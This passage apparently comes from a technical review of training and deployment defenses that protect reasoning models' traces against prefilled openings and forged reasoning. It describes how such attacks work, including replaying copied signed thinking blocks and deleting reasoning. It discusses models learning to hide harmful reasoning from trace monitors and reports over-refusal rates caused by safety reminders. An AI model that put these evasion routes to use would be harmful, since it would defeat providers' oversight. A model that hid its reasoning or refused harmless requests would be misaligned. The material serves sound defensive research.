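| | Self-ReSET | 94.6 | 87.7 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 |
| | RECAP | 80.2 | 62.5 | 96.2 |
| | Self-ReSET | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET had the best jailbreak scores for all three models and increased refusals of harmless requests little or not at all. On plainly harmful requests, the methods' scores were closer, and RECAP was slightly ahead in a few cases. Mathematics scores stayed about the same.

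Qwen3-8B started out safer on plain requests than the distilled models, and RECAP's borrowed openings improved it no more than DAPO did. The researchers suggest that a stronger model's mistakes look less like the weak model's text, so practice on that text transfers less. That fits the results, but the reproduction may also have weakened RECAP by using Self-ReSET's yes-or-no reward. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, RECAP scored more than six points lower on WildJailbreak with a yes-or-no reward. FORTRESS is the fairer test of new attacks here, since some of the training requests came from WildJailbreak.

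RECAP did poorly in the test that restarted models from their own unsafe reasoning. In that test, the researchers also varied how much of the trace they inserted. These are the shares of safe answers.

| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | None | 13.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| | RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
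| | Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | None | 17.9 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| | RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 |
| | Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 7.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| | RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| | Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

RECAP trained on 500-word prefixes, but its models did best with the shortest prefixes and worse with those closer to 500 words, so training at one length evidently doesn't make that length easy. Self-ReSET, which cuts each trace where the guard first flags a problem, kept Qwen3-8B above 80% safety at every length. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen still gave unsafe answers to about 60% of requests when it had to answer after a complete unsafe trace.

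The scores are consistent with samples of only 106 to 131 traces per model, which would give a margin of error of up to about nine points, but most of the gaps between scores are much larger. The test favors Self-ReSET, just as Peng and colleagues' borrowed openings favored RECAP, so a developer choosing between the two methods would want to see both tested on both kinds of opening.

### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

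SARA leaves the openings alone and changes the score. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ans}},\qquad R_{\text{SA}}=1-\frac{k^*}{N}.$$

Granite Guardian scores the safety of the whole trace ($R_{\text{cot}}$) and of the answer ($R_{\text{ans}}$) between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{SA}}$ measures how early the model recognises the harm. $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k^*$ is the position, counting from 0, of the first sentence that both identifies the request as harmful and uses that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. If no sentence does so, $k^*=N$ and $R_{\text{SA}}=0$.

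In a trace of 20 sentences, recognition at sentence 2 gives $R_{\text{SA}}=1-2/20=0.9$, and recognition at sentence 15 gives $1-15/20=0.25$. If Granite Guardian gave both the trace and the answer full marks, the total rewards would be 0.95 and 0.625. But a trace with 15 sentences of harmful planning would not get full marks, so the table uses invented but more realistic values of $R_{\text{cot}}$. The answer is perfectly safe in every row.

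| What the trace does | $R_{\text{cot}}$ | $R_{\text{SA}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm at sentence 2 and stops | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Plans to help, then recognises the harm at sentence 15 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Objects at sentence 0, then plans to help anyway | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Never names the harm but steers towards harmless advice | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |

RECAP would reward all four rows equally. SARA multiplies the two trace scores so that an early objection earns little if the model then ignores it, as in the third row. The last row shows a weakness: some safe traces never call the request harmful, and SARA gives them no reward for their reasoning. This pushes the model to state the danger even where it could redirect the user without doing so. The model can also raise $R_{\text{SA}}$ a little by writing more after it recognizes the harm, since recognition in sentence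 2 of 40 scores 0.95.

For harmless requests, SARA scores only the answer, using a judge that rates refusal from 0 to 10. Zhou and colleagues trained two distilled models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2, on 2,000 requests, half of them with a short inserted opening. In the next table, the last column gives the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that the model answered, and the other columns give results on StrongREJECT after an unsafe opening. The mismatch rate is the share of outputs whose trace and answer differ in safety.

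| Model | Training | Traces that recognise the harm | Safe answers | Mismatch rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 53.4 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 67.6 |
| | RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 | 67.0 |
| | SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 | 91.2 |
| 14 billion | None | 32.9 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 97.8 |
| | RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 19.5 | 99.6 |
| | SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 15.3 | 96.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, SARA raised the share of traces in which the model recognises the harm from 57.80% to 75.10% and halved the mismatch rate. However, safe answers fell from 99.40% to 97.44%, which is about six more unsafe answers in 313. On the larger model, the share of such traces rose by only 6 points, and there were about ten more unsafe answers. The jump in helpfulness on the smaller model is hard to explain, because the trace reward applies only to harmful requests.

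The same judge counted the recognising sentences and supplied $R_{\text{SA}}$ in training, so the model might have learned to score well with that judge. Under two judges not used in training, SARA's gains over RECAP after an unsafe opening were similar, at 15 and 18 points compared with 17 under the original judge. On SafeChain requests without tampering, the two methods were about equal under all three judges. SARA's advantage in the trace therefore appears mainly when somebody has tampered with it.

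Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller model with each part of the reward alone.

| Reward | Traces that recognise the harm | Safe answers | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 |
| Safety of the whole trace only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 15.6 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 18.5 |
| All three (SARA) | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 |

Rewarding only the safety of the whole trace did nearly as well as SARA on the mismatch rate and did not reduce answer safety, although the reward did not depend on the answer. SARA's loss in answer safety therefore seems to come from its recognition term. A developer who wants harmless traces more than explicit objections might do better with the simpler reward, though the comparison covers one model and probably one run of each version.

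Training with the inserted openings made SARA's 8-billion-parameter model less likely to recognise harm in untampered SafeChain requests. It did so in 72.8% of traces, down from 89.0% without the openings. However, the openings raised its rate of safe answers after an unsafe opening from 92.1% to 97.4%. With the answer-only reward, they made no difference to that model's answers, which were 99.8% safe without them, perhaps because openings of about 100 tokens were too easy. They did help the 14-billion-parameter model, whose rate of safe answers rose from 92.7% to 99.0%.

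A SARA run on the smaller model took about five GPU-hours, compared with roughly 150 for Self-ReSET, because SARA trained a small set of added weights on fewer requests, with 4 responses each instead of 16. The RECAP baseline was trained at the same small scale, so the comparison between SARA and RECAP may not hold at full scale.

### Scoring the two parts in preference training

A developer can also score the trace separately from the answer without reinforcement learning, by using preference training, which shifts the model's probability towards the better of several responses. Yun and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 3,000 harmful requests from the model they were training, and GPT-4o-mini scored each trace and each answer from 1 to 5. Their method, SaLT-DPO, turns the trace scores into one set of target probabilities and the answer scores into another. Each response's target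 is proportional to $\exp(s/0.25)$, where $s$ is its score, so a response that scores one point higher than another gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the target probability. A third set uses the lower of a response's two scores, so a safe answer can't make up for a harmful trace.

SaLT-DPO cut the success rate of a prefilling attack on the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen from 91.7% to 1.7%. Without the term that supervises the trace, the rate fell only to 57.0%, and 40.3% of traces on StrongREJECT were harmful, compared with 6.7% when it was included. This comparison changes only one component and is the clearest evidence in these papers that supervising the trace protects against tampering. SaLT-DPO also reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 95.6% to 74.4%. On Qwen3-8B that share fell by less than two percentage points, but an attack spread over several messages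 still succeeded half the time.

### Forged reasoning still gets through

Both kinds of change protect less against H-CoT, which puts forged reasoning in the user's message, than against unsafe openings in the trace. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed safe on 16% of H-CoT prompts before training, 50% after RECAP and 52% after SARA. The larger model went from 16% to 56% with either method. When the trace began with an unsafe opening, the trained models stayed safe at least 95% of the time.

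*Self-ReSET* reports much lower figures, using the H-CoT prompts written for DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Qwen and Llama were safe on none of them before training, on 2.0% and 10.5% after RECAP, and on 23.5% and 37.0% after Self-ReSET. The two groups used different models and judges, and perhaps different prompts, so the figures can't be pooled. Both groups found that training with prefills carries over poorly, and Self-ReSET's higher scores suggest that training on a model's own failures carries over somewhat better.

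One likely reason is that all these methods put the unsafe text inside the model's trace during training, so the model learns to abandon bad reasoning in its own turn but never practises discounting reasoning that arrives in a message. H-CoT's text also contains little that looks like a mistake to correct. SARA's more frequent recognition of harm made almost no difference here, since 50% and 52% differ by a single request if the test used the original 50. Neither group tried the obvious next experiment, which is to put forged reasoning into training messages and reward safe answers.

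### Does rewarding the trace teach a model to hide?

A readable trace is useful to developers partly because it can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts. Training that penalises harmful reasoning could make the trace less useful for this, because the model can earn the same reward by no longer planning harm or by planning it in words that the judge doesn't recognise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge research showing that traces can carry hidden information and become obfuscated under optimisation pressure, but they do not test whether SARA has this effect.

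Yun and colleagues compared six automatic judges with five people's labels for 100 responses. Every judge was less accurate on traces than on answers, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o was the best, at 90% on answers and 85% on traces. Reinforcement learning is good at exploiting a judge's consistent errors, so rewarding the trace gives it more errors to exploit.

There are some good replies. For a request for harmful instructions, a model has little to gain by hiding. The instructions have to appear in the answer to do any harm, and SARA scores the answer too, so hidden planning followed by harmful help still loses up to half the reward. (This reply is much weaker for agents, where the harm may be an action that no judge of the final answer would notice.)

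Training also changes the reasoning trace when the reward leaves it out. RECAP never scores the trace, yet it increased the share of traces that recognised the harm from 32.9% to 70.9% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Kim and Kumar saw a similar effect when they rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. In one version, they updated the model only on responses whose answers were not yet fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful during training, even though the reward favoured the opposite, because safe answers and safe reasoning were closely linked in the starting model. Since rewarding the answer affects the trace anyway, the choice is how much direct pressure to put on the trace.

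The published results only partly show whether SARA taught the models to hide harmful reasoning. The dangerous outcome for a monitor is a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer. After an unsafe opening, SARA's 8-billion-parameter model gave about 8 unsafe answers in 313, and the trace and answer differed in safety in 46 cases. At most about 8 of those mismatches can be the dangerous kind, and the rest are harmful traces with safe answers. The same ceiling for RECAP is 2. For the larger model, it is 13 with SARA and 3 with RECAP. The dangerous mismatches would become more common if SARA had taught the models to hide harmful reasoning. They may have, but nobody can tell without separate counts for the two kinds of mismatch, which Zhou and colleagues could easily publish. The outside judges they used can rule out a quirk of one judge, but not coded reasoning, because all the judges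 read the same text.

Kim and Kumar's final method, SEAR, rewards the model for openly considering the harmful interpretation, up to a cap, and then answering safely, which removes the incentive to hide. Each part of the output gets its own reward. When they instead gave every token one combined reward, the harmful reasoning kept growing and spread to harmless requests, where it made answers less helpful. After a harmful opening, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.901 for answer safety on ClearHarm and 0.815 on FORTRESS, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the same model trained on answers alone. These gains are small. Because SEAR deliberately fills the trace with harmful material, it could suit a service that hides its traces but would be a poor choice for a model with publicly downloadable weights.

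On balance, the case against rewarding the trace is strongest when a developer relies on the trace to catch misconduct that the answer wouldn't reveal, and weakest for an open-weight model answering harmful requests, where harmful text in the trace does damage by itself.

### Learning from written corrections

Other methods teach recovery with examples prepared before training. AdvChain fine-tunes a model on flawed reasoning that an expert model has reflected on and corrected. Corrective intervention inserts a word such as "wait" where the reasoning goes wrong, steers it back towards safety, and uses the result for preference training. *Self-ReSET* groups both with methods that rely on fixed examples, and argues that such examples resemble the model's own writing less and less as training goes on. The objection is reasonable but untested for these two methods, because neither appears in the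 head-to-head results for Self-ReSET or SARA. The supervised methods in those comparisons, such as STAR-1 and SafeChain, train on examples without corrected mistakes.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) builds its training examples from successful attacks. One copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote each of 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1 until another copy gave clearly harmful help. DeepSeek-V3.2 then explained what each successful prompt was really asking for, how the disguise worked and why to refuse, and ended with a refusal. Fine-tuning on these 1,000 explanations cut the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen's average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests from 66.70% to 6.66%.

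Most of the improvement came from the explanations. Training on the same prompts with only the refusals left the rate at 62.64%, and removing any one of the three parts of the explanation left it above 30%. Three standard automated attacks absent from the training data each succeeded about 1% of the time, down from between 30% and 43%.

The comparison with older methods is less convincing. Shen and colleagues report that the same model, fine-tuned on STAR-1, gave harmful help on 47.60% of StrongREJECT requests. *Self-ReSET* and Yun and colleagues also trained that model on STAR-1, but found unsafe answers to only 1.9% and 2.6%. Such a large gap suggests that Shen and colleagues' baseline was poorly trained, which would exaggerate their method's advantage.

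The main experiments also include no tampered reasoning and no test of over-refusal. Each example pairs an attack in the request with reasoning that is sound from the first sentence, so none shows the model's own trace going wrong. The model might still do well against H-CoT, which is also a disguise in a message, and that would be worth testing.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mostly on who can read the trace and what the developer uses it for.

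| Situation | Method to start with | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users never see the trace, and the developer can afford reinforcement learning | Self-ReSET | Openings from other models as well as the model's own |
| Anyone can read the trace, as with open weights | SARA, or its whole-trace reward alone | Unsafe answers, which may rise slightly |
| A monitor reads the trace to catch misconduct | An answer-only reward, with RECAP's or Self-ReSET's openings | Unsafe answers that follow safe-looking traces |
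| No reinforcement learning available | SaLT-DPO | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Very little data or computing time | About 1,000 dual-adversarial explanations | Every kind of tampering |

Self-ReSET and SARA change different parts of the same procedure, so a developer could combine them by using prefixes from the buffer and scoring the trace as well as the answer. It would also make sense to include some borrowed openings, so that the model can keep practicing after its own failures become rare. Nobody has published results for either combination. The two methods' benefits might overlap, since both make models more likely to correct themselves partway through the trace.

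Before choosing any of the reinforcement-learning methods, the developer should sample a few dozen continuations from unsafe openings and count the recoveries. If there are almost none, shorter openings or a graded reward may help. It may also help to put a safety instruction in the system message during training, so that safe responses turn up often enough to reward, and remove it for testing, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. Their reward gave the answer three-quarters of the weight and the trace one-quarter. On VibeThinker-3B, the share of unsafe outputs, traces included, fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. That was a single training run on one small model, and they did not test it on tampered traces in the main experiments.

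None of these methods is enough on its own for developers who expect forged reasoning in messages or web pages. The best result on H-CoT, 56%, came from a model that withstood 99% of the unsafe openings placed in its trace.

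## Protecting the reasoning trace in a deployed system

Recovery training changes how a model responds to unsafe text in its reasoning trace. The provider that runs the model can also limit who can put text there. The provider may be the company that trained the model or a business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers. It can inspect incoming requests, verify any earlier reasoning they include, and monitor the new trace as the model writes it.

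### Refusing text in the model's turn

A provider that receives a prefill can continue it, ignore it or return an error. The table combines a mid-2026 survey by Brůna and colleagues with Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

| Service | Continues a prefilled answer? | Accepts reasoning text from the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, Google's native interface | no | no |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible interface | yes | no |
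| DeepSeek V4, beta interface | yes | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes, with reasoning off | no |
| Claude 4.6 and later | no, returns an error | only reasoning that Claude wrote |
| OpenAI's two main interfaces | no, ignores it | no |

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error when a request includes a prefill, whether or not reasoning is on. Anthropic is retiring the older models that accept prefills. Its *Claude Platform release notes* list November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own service.

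The second row of the table describes the gap that Brůna and colleagues found. Google had removed prefilling from its native interface for Gemini 3, but a second interface, which lets software written for OpenAI's service call Gemini, still accepted it. They obtained all their Gemini results through this second interface. They reported the vulnerability to the affected providers on May 20, 2026, so Google may have closed the gap since. DeepSeek's fill-in-the-middle feature similarly provides another way to prefill.

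A provider can test for such gaps harmlessly by sending every interface a question about the capital of France, with a reply that already begins "Bananas are", and checking whether the answer continues about bananas. Returning an error is better than silently ignoring the prefill, because a tester who doesn't know the interface dropped it may wrongly conclude that the model resisted it.

Even if a provider closes every prefill interface, people can still influence the first words of a reply in other ways. Brůna and colleagues list a system message that dictates the output format, example exchanges that establish a pattern, and a setting that raises the probability of chosen tokens. With the first two, the model writes its own opening and can decline. The third is closer to a true prefill, so a provider that blocks prefills should restrict it too.

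### Checking reasoning that comes back

A model that uses tools often stops partway through its turn. It asks for a database lookup, for example, and the customer's software runs the lookup and sends back the result along with the model's earlier reasoning. If that reasoning travels as plain text, the customer can rewrite it on the way. Anthropic prevents this by encrypting it. Suppose the book club's assistant runs on a recent Claude model and can look up how far each member has read. A member asks who the culprit is, and the exchange goes like this:

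1. The model reasons that it should check the member's progress and calls the lookup tool. The service returns the reasoning as a "thinking block" with two parts. One is readable text, which is either empty or a summary by a different model. The other is a signature, which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form.
2. The club's software runs the lookup, finds that the member is on chapter 3, and sends back the whole conversation, including the block and the result.
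3. The service decrypts the signature. This confirms that Claude wrote the block and restores the original reasoning. If the readable part was empty, the service ignores anything the club's software has written there.
4. On the newest models, the service also compares the system message, the list of tools and all earlier messages with those that preceded the block when Claude wrote it. If anything differs, it returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this setting, drops the block.
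5. The model reads the lookup result after its own original reasoning and writes its answer.

Suppose an intruder can edit the club's stored conversations. An invented thinking block would fail at step 3 because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for it. The intruder could instead copy a genuine block from a conversation with a member who had finished the book, where the model had concluded that it could discuss the ending. The copied block's signature would be valid because it shows only that Claude wrote the reasoning, not which conversation it came from. Step 4, which Anthropic calls the prefix check, detects the copy.

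Step 4 applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. According to its support article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic introduced the step because customers were editing earlier messages to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, which they could then use to train other models. The step wasn't introduced to stop tampering, so its protection against copied reasoning is a side effect.

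Gemini models return "thought signatures", which Google's *Thought signatures* describes as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 returns an error if a signature is missing during a tool call. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says this stricter rule is meant to improve performance in tool use, so it also has a purpose other than security.

These checks can disrupt ordinary use. Applications that shorten old conversations, insert reminders or change the list of tools midway can now trigger errors, and dropping the affected blocks can make the model use many more tokens. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that in January 2026, customers who moved conversations from one cloud platform to another received errors about invalid signatures. The temporary advice was to keep each conversation on one platform.

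### What a signature doesn't cover

Forged reasoning in a user message or web page arrives as ordinary text, so it needs no signature. Even though the service handles it correctly, the model may still treat it as its own reasoning because of its style.

The model's past answers are also sent as plain text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the developers' guide to the prefix check, explains how to include a turn that another company's model wrote. The check looks for changes since Claude wrote a block, so a false history passes if it was there from the first request. Customers can leave out reasoning from earlier turns, as long as no tool call is in progress and they don't remove a block between two that they keep. An intruder could use this to delete the passage where the model noticed something suspicious.

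Claude's own reasoning can also be harmful. If a planted document persuades Claude in the middle of a task, the resulting reasoning still carries a valid signature. Anthropic advises customers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the text first appears, because the text may have influenced later reasoning. It also advises using only tool results to give Claude files that the user wouldn't expect it to trust. This labelling probably helps less than it should, given how much more gpt-oss-20b relied on the style of text than on the markers around it.

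For agents, then, it is worth limiting what a fooled model can do. Since October 2026, agents on Anthropic's managed service can fetch a web address only if it has already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message, a search result or a page the agent has fetched. If an attacker tricks an agent into putting a password into a new web address, the agent gets an error. An attacker's page can still supply an address for the agent to visit, but the attacker wrote that address before knowing the password.

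Encrypting the reasoning trace so that users never see the raw text also makes forgery harder, because forged reasoning tends to work better in the target model's own style and attackers have less of that style to copy. Anthropic's service never shows the raw trace, and several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. An attacker may still be able to copy a related model's reasoning.

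### Screening with a guard model

Following guidance from OWASP, a security nonprofit, Brůna and colleagues recommend using guard models to screen any supplied prefill and reasoning along with the user's request. They add that guard models cost money and that people can attack them too.

The guard has to check the request and the prefill together. The stock opening in Brůna and colleagues' tests only agrees to help, so a guard that checked it alone would have no reason to flag it. A provider that wants to keep prefilling for harmless uses could also limit prefills to a few characters, which is enough to start a JSON object but not to make an argument.

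Screening the trace while the model writes it is more expensive. Take a trace of 50 steps with 40 tokens each. If the guard rereads everything from the beginning after each step, it reads

$$40 \times (1+2+\dots+50) = 51{,}000$$

tokens, or about 25 times the length of the trace. A streaming guard like the one in Self-ReSET reads each token once, or about 2,000 in all. Stopping after the first three steps would cut the rereading guard's total to 240.

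More checks also mean more false alarms. A guard that wrongly flags a harmless step 1% of the time, independently at each step, would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step traces, but only 3% if it checked only the first three steps. Real errors cluster on the same difficult requests, so the actual rate for long traces would be lower. Guards also miss unsafe traces, as the guard in Self-ReSET often did.

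When a service encrypts its reasoning traces, only the provider can do this screening. Encryption stops customers from rewriting the reasoning, but it also stops them from monitoring it, because they see at most a summary.

When the guard flags a problem, the simplest response is to end the request, but the system can also end only the reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small monitoring model that follows the trace and inserts the end-of-reasoning marker when the reasoning becomes risky or runs longer than the question needs. Closing the reasoning too early can also make answers much less accurate. In the paper's experiments, placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply made seven open-weight models skip their reasoning on at least 90% of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by roughly 80% of its original value.

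Cutting the reasoning short made s1-32B safer, but emptying the trace left gpt-oss-120b highly vulnerable to a prefilled answer. A provider should therefore measure the effect on its own model before doing either.

### Steering the trace with a reminder

The guard can also trigger a correction. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) describes SafeThink, in which a guard scores the trace so far from −1 to 1 after each reasoning step. If the score is 0 or higher, the step stays. Otherwise, the software treats the reasoning as unsafe, discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again, with three samples.

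SafePath (2025) is simpler than SafeThink. Its version without training puts "Let's think about safety first" at the start of every trace. Thinking Intervention (2025) inserts or revises chosen words in the trace to guide the model, for safety or other purposes. SafeThink adds a guard, which leaves most harmless requests untouched.

Ghosal and colleagues treat the choice of phrase as an optimisation problem. Let $z_{<t}$ be the trace before step $t$, $s$ a candidate phrase and $R$ the guard's score. They want

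$$\min_s\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t},s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[R(z_t)\ge\tau\big]\ge\rho.$$

The first part measures how far the phrase shifts the model's predictions, and the condition requires a safe next step with probability at least $\rho$. The goal is to find the phrase that meets this condition with the smallest shift. GPT-4 suggested short corrections for a sample of unsafe traces, and the researchers tested these once in advance and used the best one in all their experiments. Phrases that mentioned safety raised the score above the threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not.

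Without the phrase, even the best of 20 continuations stayed below the threshold on average, whereas two samples were enough with it. This fits the finding that models commit early to refusing or complying. The model can produce a safe continuation, but under attack it hardly ever does so without the phrase.

The researchers tested six open-weight models that reason about images and text, using jailbreaks written as text or hidden in images. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or answer of any of three responses. The table shows averages for five of the models. MathVista contains mathematics questions about images. The last column is the average of the times published for each model.

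| Defence | Attack success rate | MathVista accuracy | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% | 7.6 |
| Emptied trace | 31.1% | 54.4% | 4.6 |
| Short fixed trace | 31.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 |
| SafePath | 31.8% | 60.9% | 7.3 |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% | 7.9 |

SafeThink was by far the best defence and added about 0.3 seconds per reply. Using a different guard hardly changed the results, but raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowered MathVista accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% for one model and from 64.7% to 60.5% for another, with little gain in safety.

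In three models, allowing the reminder only in the first three steps was enough to reduce attack success to a low level. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that early steps set the direction of the trace. That is likely, but every version of the experiment started steering at the first step. A test that started at the tenth step would show whether a late reminder still works, which a provider needs to know if somebody else wrote the beginning of the trace.

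All the attacks SafeThink was tested on were in the user's message or image, so the models wrote their own traces. SafeThink might behave differently if the trace opened with unsafe text supplied by someone else. The guard scores everything written so far, so 500 words of unsafe text could keep the score below the threshold and trigger repeated reminders even after the model had returned to safe reasoning. Deleting the opening is the better defence if the provider knows that a customer supplied it, while steering is more useful when the model produced the unsafe reasoning itself.

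The guard also limits how well this can work. In a preliminary test with one model, GPT-4 judged only about 90% of the responses above the threshold to be safe.

A bigger gap concerns over-refusal, where a guard blocks harmless requests that sound harmful. MathVista questions rarely trigger a guard, so good scores on them are weak evidence that it avoids over-refusal. Ri and colleagues measured over-refusal for SafePath on four text models.

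| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

On Phi-4-Reasoning, the reminder prevented 15 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and caused 33 needless refusals per hundred harmless ones. Ri and colleagues also found that reminders usually made the trace switch less often between refusing and complying, which suggests that reminders push models towards refusal more than they prompt reflection. SafeThink should cause fewer needless refusals because it leaves most harmless traces unchanged, but a provider would have to test this on harmless requests that look dangerous.

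### Why the attack and the defence need the same access

SafeThink's reminder is also an edit to the model's reasoning, and it works in the same way as an unsafe opening, so a model that ignored all reasoning it hadn't written would resist both.

The defence therefore depends on who can write to the trace. If only the provider's software can, the provider gets the benefit of the reminders without the risk of an attacker adding unsafe text. If customers can too, an attacker can follow each reminder with another unsafe passage, much as repeated resets undo a model's own recovery.

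Developers might reasonably train a model for prefill awareness, the ability to notice text it did not write, but this could weaken such reminders. A provider that plans to use both should check that the model still follows the reminder after training.

### What disappears with prefilling

Prefilling had ordinary uses besides getting a reply in JSON. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from before the change, also recommended starting a reply with a character's name in brackets to keep a long role-play on track. Anthropic now directs developers to structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a given format, and to instructions in the system message. Structured outputs are a good replacement for the JSON opening. Instructions are a weaker replacement for the character's name, since the model may drift from them, while a prefilled name is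 already in the reply.

Several groups tested Claude models from late 2025 by prefilling them, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat those tests on Claude 4.6 or later through the public service, which returns an error when it receives a prefill. The error protects users as well as a resistant model would, but outsiders can't tell whether the model itself is still resistant. That matters if an overlooked interface accepts prefills or someone steals the model's parameters. Providers could make some outside testing possible by giving selected researchers an interface that still accepts prefills.

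Without such access, the main source is the system card, the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefilling as an evaluation criterion, citing the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 3, they cite Google's reports of adversarial testing and outside evaluation, which are broader categories than prefilling. Knowing that a developer tested prefilling is useful, but the result is hard to interpret unless the card reports the factors that changed scores in published studies, such as where testers inserted the text and how many tries they allowed.

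### Models that the attacker runs

None of these protections can be enforced on an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the parameters can leave out the guard and the reminder, and no server checks signatures. The only protection left is whatever resistance the model learned in training, and an attacker can remove much of that too, as in the copies of gpt-oss-120b modified not to refuse.

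A business that hosts an open-weight model can protect the reasoning trace better than the model's developer can, because it can reject prefills, screen traces and insert reminders for its own customers. It also sees the raw trace, so it can monitor more than a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can. It should check its serving software first, because a library that continues prefilled text by default will expose that feature to customers unless the business turns it off.
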